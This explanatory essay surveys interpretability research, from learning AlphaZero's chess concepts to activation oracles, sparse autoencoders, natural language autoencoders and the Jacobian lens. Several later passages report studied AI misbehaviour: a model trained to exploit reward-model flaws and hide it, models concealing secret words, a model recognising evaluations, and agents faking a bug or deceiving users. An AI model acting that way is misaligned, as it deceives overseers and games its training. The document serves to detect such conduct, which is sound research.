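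Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines these ideas. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before the study session and two of four afterward, and called an idea in another of its puzzles "not natural". The Lichess post's explanation does not easily account for such gains, since a short session is unlikely to have improved a world-class player's calculation. But the session could have changed which moves the player thought worth calculating, and that may be much of what it means to learn a chess concept.

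It is harder to work out what the puzzles for one concept have in common. In the other published puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two puzzles is not immediately clear. They related the concept's vector to those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these ideas are far too general to help a player choose a move.

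Some of AlphaZero's choices may also reflect aims that differ from a human player's. It is trained to find the best move against perfect play, whereas a person may want to tire an opponent, exploit a known weakness or avoid a long calculation with little time left. The study suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A person could understand one of AlphaZero's plans and still have good reasons not to choose it.

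The experiment gives reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something useful from a model's internal representations without anyone first naming it. It gives less evidence that they learned a concept outside human chess rather than new uses for old ones. Either way, people learned from AlphaZero even though it lacked human explanations.

### When a correct rule makes learners worse

AlphaZero's solutions helped the grandmasters, but a machine's knowledge can be correct and still make a learner perform worse. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a system to teach people what it has learned so that they perform better. Researchers have since tested when such teaching succeeds, using a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players choose territories on islands, and the winning combinations correspond to the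 lines in the ordinary game.

A program learned a winning strategy as a set of logical rules, which the researchers turned into written and visual explanations. They defined the explanatory effect as

effect = accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after learning without it.

The researchers proposed that a rule helps only if it falls inside a "cognitive window", meaning that it is not too complicated to state and does not require a person to keep too much in mind while applying it. Explanations inside the window led to better play than learning alone. Explanations outside it had a negative effect, leading to significantly worse play, even though they came from a theory the machine had learned successfully.

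A calculation from tic-tac-toe shows why the second limit matters. Suppose each player has made two moves, leaving five empty squares. One correct rule is to choose a move that lets you win next turn whatever your opponent does. Checking a single move can mean considering 12 continuations, because your opponent has four replies and you have three follow-ups to each. Another rule is to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. Your opponent can't block both pairs, so you will win. To apply this rule, you only have to look at the eight lines on the board.

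The researchers had given the program the idea of a pair. The program didn't need this human concept to play perfectly, but having it made it possible to express the program's strategy in a form people could use. Human concepts may therefore be valuable for teaching even when a machine doesn't need them.

How far this applies to chess is uncertain. Noughts and crosses has a complete solution, while AlphaZero's concepts have exceptions and depend on a lot of calculation. The window presumably also depends on the learner, since a grandmaster can follow a ten-move continuation that would confuse a beginner. Schut and colleagues expect that weaker players might need something other than example positions. People may fail to learn a machine's concept because it is too hard to use, even if it is correct.

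### Whether capable models end up with the same concepts

AlphaZero reinvented many human chess concepts without studying any human games, which raises the possibility that capable learners generally arrive at similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for a broad version of this idea, that the representations of different neural networks are becoming more alike and moving toward a shared statistical model of reality. The paper calls this shared model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

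The evidence includes comparisons between models trained on images and models trained on text. As these models get larger, things that are close together in one model's representation are increasingly close together in the other's. Researchers can measure this by giving an image model a set of photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, they find its ten nearest neighbours in the image model's representation, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If four of the ten neighbours match, the overlap is 40 percent. This works even though individual activations in the two models don't correspond to each other.

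If the hypothesis is right, human explanations could matter less in the long run, because models that start with different concepts would end up with similar representations. But models could converge on concepts that people lack. They could also agree because they all learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, and so share human habits as well as facts about the world. AlphaZero's training data contained no human games, so its human-like concepts are better evidence on this point, though only for chess.

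*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) considers whether brains share the representation that models are moving toward. If they do, larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely, as should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data. Even a close match would not rule out machine-only concepts, because two representations can be similar overall and still differ in a few important places.

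Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612, while models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. Training made the models less alike overall, and much of their similarity must therefore come from their common design.

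This result doesn't refute the hypothesis, as the paper points out. Untrained networks may be similar because they do little to transform a shared input, while trained ones could be less similar but for more interesting reasons. The paper suggests that language models come to represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. Something similar may be true of chess programs, since probes often found human concepts in AlphaZero's early layers, and Schut and colleagues looked for new ones near the end of the network. But language models and chess programs are very different, so this loose resemblance is only suggestive.

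Other critics question what the measurements mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If an activation responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, it is unclear whether it represents horses or the wider category of things that look like horses. Even a perfect similarity score between two networks would not resolve this, and the score could reflect a shared flaw in their data, as it might if two X-ray models had both learned to recognise the same scanner settings. To suggest that the problem may have practical consequences, the paper cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which challenges the claim on technical grounds.

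Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). The paper argues that the models and their size are unlikely to explain the similarity by themselves, because a representation also depends on the data researchers use to compare the models. Most tests have used still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports little work on models that predict the results of actions, which are closer to what a chess player or a scientist needs.

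Researchers could help fill this gap by training several chess programs with different random starting weights and different designs, then running Schut and colleagues' search on each. If the same machine-only concepts kept appearing, they would more likely be facts about chess than quirks of one network. If each program had different concepts, people might still learn useful ideas from them, but the programs would not be converging on a single better understanding of the game.

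## Tools that put a model's internal representations into words

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from example positions because nobody could state those concepts precisely. A doctor or biologist would usually prefer a description, which is easier to question, test and pass on. Several tools can help describe what a network represents. Some require people to label examples of every concept in advance, while others require almost no preparation, but all of them use human concepts at some stage.

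### Testing for a concept people already have

Probes need the most preparation because researchers must label examples of a concept before fitting a probe for it. TCAV, an earlier method that De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also starts from examples. Users collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answer is to that concept.

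In the two-sign case, experts could build a probe for *a* but not for *b*. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition by Freiesleben under which part of a model represents a human concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing it changes the concept's role in the prediction. A successful probe would not be enough to meet this definition, because it tests only the first condition.

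### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about another model's activations, so researchers don't have to fit a new probe for every concept. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the models they wanted to study. The copy's prompt contains a question, such as whether a review is positive, and a placeholder token for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the program adds the activation **v** to the placeholder's own activation **h**:

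new **h** = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|.

Here |**h**| is the length of **h**. The formula rescales **v** to that length, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were questions made from existing yes-or-no datasets. In the rest, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. These examples needed no labelling because the answers were already in the text.

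Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could recover information that was not in the prompt. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read activations. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The oracles read these models' activations for a prompt that gave only a person's name. Those for open-weight models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent. The open-weight models got more than 80 percent right when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

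For more ordinary questions, an oracle might work out the original text and then answer as any reader would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this with better training questions. They had another language model split a reasoning trace in two and write a question about the second part that was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then had to answer it using activations from the first part. This made the answers more specific, but the oracles still often invented details. Extra training on particular tasks did not make them better than simple linear probes.

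Repeating a question helps filter out invented answers. On a version of the secret-word test, an oracle's answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3 percent were right, but only about a fifth of cases produced one.

Human concepts enter an oracle through the questions and the known answers, but the questions can be quite open. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on material such as risky financial advice. They asked it only what was happening in the text, and the answers helped an auditing program identify the subject of the training.

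### Finding features before naming them

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone and leaves the naming until afterwards. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons. The autoencoder therefore expands each activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero:

1. An encoder calculates a strength for each feature from the activation **a**, and sets any negative strengths to zero.
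2. A decoder multiplies each feature's strength by a learned direction and adds the results together to get **â**, a reconstruction of the activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = average of |**a** − **â**|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

Suppose a network has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (0.8, 0.6) exactly by using the third feature at strength 1, or the first two at strengths 0.8 and 0.6. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

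If scans with only *b* tend to produce that activation, the autoencoder can learn a feature for *b* without anyone labelling it. Researchers would then have to notice the feature, look at the scans where it is strongest, and try to say what those scans have in common. Parisini and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder does not select features for their relevance to a task, so the feature for *b* might be among thousands of others for scanner settings and image quality. It might also be missing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes researchers who thought their own set of features was orders of magnitude short of complete, and adds that nobody has precisely defined a complete set.

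A feature that clearly tracks a concept may also have little effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Switching off one of these features only modestly weakened the model's preference for that name, and with 15 switched off at once, the model still chose the right name in 98 percent of sentences. The most selective features tended to have the least effect. The experiment covers one old model and one kind of sentence, but it shows why researchers need to change a feature, not just observe it, before treating it as part of the reason for an answer.

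### Bottlenecks built from a model's own features

The lists of concepts for ordinary bottlenecks can be poor. De Santis and colleagues found that language models asked for signs of skin disease often suggested things no photograph could show, such as "warm to the touch". They built the list from a trained image classifier instead:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations.
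2. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not. GPT-4.1 suggested a short name, which could not be the name of one of the answers.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learned to predict these marks, and a simple final layer learned to predict the answer from the concept scores.

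The autoencoder already scores each feature, but De Santis and colleagues added the third step because they regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about a feature. Training on the marks makes each score match the meaning of its name more closely, but loses anything in the original feature that the name misses. If GPT-4.1 recognizes that the scans for *b* all have a wide optic disc, the new model learns *b*. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 will probably offer the nearest familiar phrase, and the new model will learn what that phrase describes instead of *b*.

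The table gives the percentage of images each kind of model classified correctly. The bottlenecks were limited so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95 percent of the total contribution to a class's score.

| Task | Unrestricted classifier | Best other bottleneck | Bottleneck from the classifier's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
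| Everyday images | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

A model's own concepts therefore seem to preserve more of its accuracy than concepts listed in advance. Some of the remaining gap in accuracy may come from features without good names, and some from the limit of about five concepts.

Relaxing that limit raises accuracy but also allows leakage. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the training. The real concepts did better than the random words with three to five concepts per decision, but only about as well with ten or more. Engineers Ireland quotes De Santis as warning that a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

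The named scores can still help find mistakes. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma because it had scored a photograph highly for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. The phrase comes from the existing vocabulary of dermatology, as expected when a language model trained on human text chooses the names.

### Training a model to describe itself

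Naming features one at a time is slow when a single layer can have more than 100,000 of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to write the descriptions directly. They also trained models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment:

- Swapping an activation. A model is completing "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace one of its activations with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". Does the answer change, and to what?
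- Removing a hint. A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B". Would the model's answer change without it?

Li and colleagues tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They trained both models on the same explanations.

| What the model explains | Explained by itself | Explained by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
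| Whole activations of Llama-3.1-8B (correlation × 100) | 49.7 | 21.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Effect of swapping activations in Qwen3-8B (% exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B (% exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Self-explanation did better in each comparison and needed less data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

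Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack. For features, much of the advantage may come from the explainer's activations having the same format as those it describes. The closely related Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's activations, and 74.1 after separate training to convert them into its own format. The hint test is different because the explainer reads only text. A copy of the model can presumably do well on that test by working out how it would answer with and without the hint.

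Language models wrote most of the feature descriptions, so familiar concepts enter at that step. Li and colleagues scored the descriptions by having another model use them to predict where each feature would be active. The trained explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher (45.1) than those in the original database (43.3). This is a small but direct example of a learner surpassing the explanations it was trained on, probably because errors in individual descriptions partly cancelled out during training.

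The labels in the two experiments depend less on human judgement because they record what happened when the researchers changed something. They can therefore be right where people would be wrong, and Christiano and colleagues' example lacks labels of this kind. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions where removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training on the measurements largely corrected this. Such training would not directly teach a model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, because no experiment of this kind can settle them.

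### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder learns by reconstructing activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it passes them through sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They built it from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. A verbalizer takes an activation **h** and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation, AR(*z*). Training reduces

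loss = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the original activation and those in the reconstruction. Because the reconstructor never sees **h**, the description has to carry the information.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. It turns text into numbers, and a small change in its parameters changes those numbers slightly, so the training procedure can use calculus to find changes that reduce the error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer because it outputs words, and words like "rabbit" and "mouse" have no intermediate values between them. A small change in its parameters only makes some words more likely than others, so the training procedure can't trace the error back through a finished description. The verbalizer also has no correct description to copy.

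Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and descriptions with lower reconstruction error get higher rewards. For open-weight models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions within a group, as DeepSeek did with attempts at the same question. Training then makes the better descriptions more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the descriptions readable.

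The verbalizer needed initial training because an untrained copy of the model, which had never received an activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense. The team cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" there. One text about Korean history stopped partway through the word "Joseon", and Claude's summary noted that the dynasty's name needed completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. Claude had seen only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about what the activation contained. This step brought human language and ideas about what matters in a text into the method.

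The team measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation).

The reconstruction score is the fraction by which the descriptions reduce error compared with always guessing the average, so 0 means they don't help and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, if always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.7 would cut the error from 0.325 to 0.15.

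The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose only from 83 to 86 percent. The method also requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe.

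### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line included a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line.

To test this, the team edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction **Δ**, which they added to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

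new **h** = **h** + α × |**h**| × **Δ** / |**Δ**|.

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located that model's planning.

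Putting "mouse" into the description may simply make the model more likely to write that word, but another experiment makes this less likely as a general explanation. When the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but hidden instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even ones, it almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction, even though the edit mentioned no particular number. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

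### Tracing unprompted Russian replies

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In the Russian case, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In all five conversations the team examined, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely any other foreign language.

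The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples that had begun as conversations in another language, where someone had translated the user's message into English but not the reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The faulty training examples are better evidence for the descriptions than plausibility alone, because they exist whether or not the verbalizer was right. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the replies. The case also shows an advantage over an activation oracle, which answers questions. The researchers would have had little reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian, and if they had, the question might have prompted a "yes".

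Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which the researchers knew the hidden cause. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. The model had then learned to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions, but not the training data, found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other tools such as sparse autoencoders.

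But the verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents. Some of what it described may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. The descriptions would still help an investigator find the motive, but they are weaker evidence that the activations contained everything described.

The same method can describe what training has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. Researchers could similarly compare two copies of a model, one trained on answers alone and the other on answers with human explanations, to see what the explanations changed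 internally.

### What a good reconstruction shows about truth

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer has only two activations to describe, one from texts about cats and one from texts about dogs. If it writes "ships" for cats and "trains" for dogs, the reconstructor can learn which activation goes with which word and reconstruct both perfectly, even though both descriptions are false.

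Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection in general terms and compare it to the problem with reasoning traces, which can accompany an answer without showing what produced it. There is some evidence that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

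Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of these changes made reconstruction much worse, so the information was probably in the meaning of the text and not in its exact wording. But these tests would miss a code for cats and dogs that used the word "ships", because the French translation would work just as well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) includes a stricter test, which uses a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer and so could not have learned a private code with it.

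A complete code of this kind is unlikely after training on sensible summaries. A description is more likely to get the general subject right and some details wrong, as the team often found. If a text is about the Joseon dynasty, naming a king it doesn't mention could still help the reconstructor, because the name points to the right country and period. When the team deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one about a related subject hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The results varied too much to check any single claim this way.

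Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the autoencoder, like the faulty training examples in the Russian case. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets up tests with known answers. One test uses activations from English essays, each by a writer with one of nine first languages, to check whether the descriptions identify that language. Knowing the writer's first language could help a model predict the next word, but its training probably didn't teach it to mention the language.

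When nobody can know the truth directly, researchers can check whether the descriptions change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by looking for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test, which it often did not mention in its output. According to Anthropic, the descriptions contained such signs on 26 percent of the problems in one programming benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to sound more natural tended to reduce these signs. These results support the general trend, though not the exact percentages.

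A high score also doesn't show that a description is complete. Suppose *b* accounts for 1 percent of the variation in a medical model's activations. A verbalizer that never mentioned *b* could still reach an FVE of 0.99, and training would push it only slightly toward including *b*. The Anthropic team reached 0.6 to 0.8, and the unexplained variation could be noise, familiar details that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or the sign that the experts had overlooked.

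## How far those tools depend on human concepts

The experts may have overlooked that sign because they have no word for it. A tool could still describe it by combining familiar words, just as someone who had never heard of zebras could recognise one from the phrase "a horse with black and white stripes". A few words are enough if *b* is a slightly wide optic disc, but if *b* is the sum of 100 tiny differences in the retina, an accurate description would be a long formula that no doctor could apply by eye.

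A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁷⁰⁵ different texts of 150 tokens, so there are more than enough possible descriptions. But a person has to get the same information from the text as the reconstructor does, and training on reconstruction doesn't ensure this.

### Carthage and the false start

A natural language autoencoder gets its first vocabulary from another language model's summaries of what the studied model might represent. In a 2026 test, researchers altered those summaries to see what would survive reinforcement learning. They used Anthropic's published code and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

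The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that all ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from every description within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, for example through metaphors about its merchants. After 100 rounds, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6 percent did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one of them about a Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for it.

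A sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstructor, and it used up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. Training removed such sentences because they were uninformative. A false statement can be informative, so training would not necessarily remove it.

The researchers tested this by asking Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. In summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. It still quoted the last word of the text correctly, as it almost always did in its false summaries.

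The table compares this version with the ordinary one. Reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained. A claim is plausible if it is true of the text, for example if it says that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs.

| Initial summaries | Reconstruction before reinforcement learning | Reconstruction after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
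| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that began with false summaries ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary version, although more than 99 percent of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary version's claims became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims against the texts, so the grades don't directly measure whether a claim is true of the activation, though a description that calls a recipe a text about dogs is probably wrong about both.

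The researchers suggest two explanations for the good reconstruction. The few true parts of the summaries may be enough, especially the part about the last token. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary consistently with the text. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to connect "Portuguese" with texts about Latin America. This would be a milder form of the private code in which "ships" stands for cats.

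This was one small, fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were right, 28 percent of those about particular entities, and 24 percent of those about details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower than the small model's, at 0.61 compared with 0.70, which is another reason not to treat that score as a measure of accuracy.

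A new concept would probably appear among the details, where even the better verbalizer is usually wrong. Suppose the verbalizer writes "image from an older scanner" whenever *b* is present. The reconstructor could learn to recover *b* from that phrase, but a doctor would think it described the equipment. To find out what the phrase indicates, someone would have to compare the scans that produce it with those that don't, as they would for an unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder.

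### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, avoids invented descriptions because it doesn't write any. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a fixed calculation to rank the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how much an activation tends to promote them, either immediately or later in the text:

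1. For an activation **h** in one layer, they calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
2. They average such matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. They multiply **h** by J to estimate its typical effect on the final layer.
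4. They apply the model's own output step, which rescales the result and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each token:

scores = W × rescaled(J**h**).

Averaging over contexts separates what an activation generally promotes from what it promotes in one context. Suppose an activation raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten contexts, but raises "eight" by 4 in only one of them, a question about legs. "Eight" ranks first in that context, but the lens ranks "spider" higher because its average increase over all ten is 2, compared with 0.4 for "eight".

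The lens needs no labelled examples or guessed summaries. It depends on human concepts through its vocabulary, because it has one direction for each token. This can split up even a concept with an ordinary name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that the two words belong together. Gurnee and colleagues also have a preliminary way of finding directions for longer phrases. Sometimes the top words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these cases are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

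*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example from biology. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function, which biologists had already named. If Claude had grouped proteins by a property that nobody had noticed, the lens could have shown only words loosely related to it.

### How much lies outside the J-space

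Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for everything that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation at any layer.

Much of the other 90 percent seems to be grammar and other bookkeeping rather than concepts without names. Familiar concepts also lie mostly outside the J-space. The researchers found a direction for each of many named concepts by recording activations as the model prepared to talk about it, and only 6 to 7 percent of a typical direction's variation was inside the J-space.

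That small part has a large effect on what the model does. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

The next table shows how often such replacements worked in two larger tests. In one, Claude chose an item from a category such as sports, and the replacement succeeded if the new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers. In the other, Claude answered two-step questions like the one about spiders, and the replacement succeeded only if the new answer became the most likely one.

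| What the researchers replaced | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word direction from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a direction found without the lens | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 5% | 28% |

The success rates in the last row fell to 0 and 6 percent when the researchers also stopped the replaced concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A concept therefore seems to influence what Claude reports and how it reasons silently mainly through the part of the concept that corresponds to words.

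Claude can also use information that never enters the J-space. To continue text with fixed-width lines, it must track how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

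The character count resembles an expert's tacit knowledge, since the model uses it without having it ready to report. But the count entered the J-space only when a question prompted it, and experts who have never heard of *b* would not know to ask about it.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model remained fluent, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version of the test, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably because the intermediate steps were then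 in the text.

These results suggest that a model might be able to use a concept that has no word only for routine tasks, such as classifying scans, and not to combine it with other ideas. But the results would look much the same if the model also reasoned with directions that match no word and that the lens cannot find. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures only part of the relevant structure. In some layers, the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the J-space affected the next layer more strongly than the word directions did.

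### Training on reflections

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things could change its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by starting Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and interrupting each one partway through with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of the same model, given principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, wrote replies that used those principles to reflect on the situation. The researchers then trained the model on only these replies, without supplying the principles or showing it how to finish the tasks.

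In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, it had to write a progress report after being placed in 27 transcripts where an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive a user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

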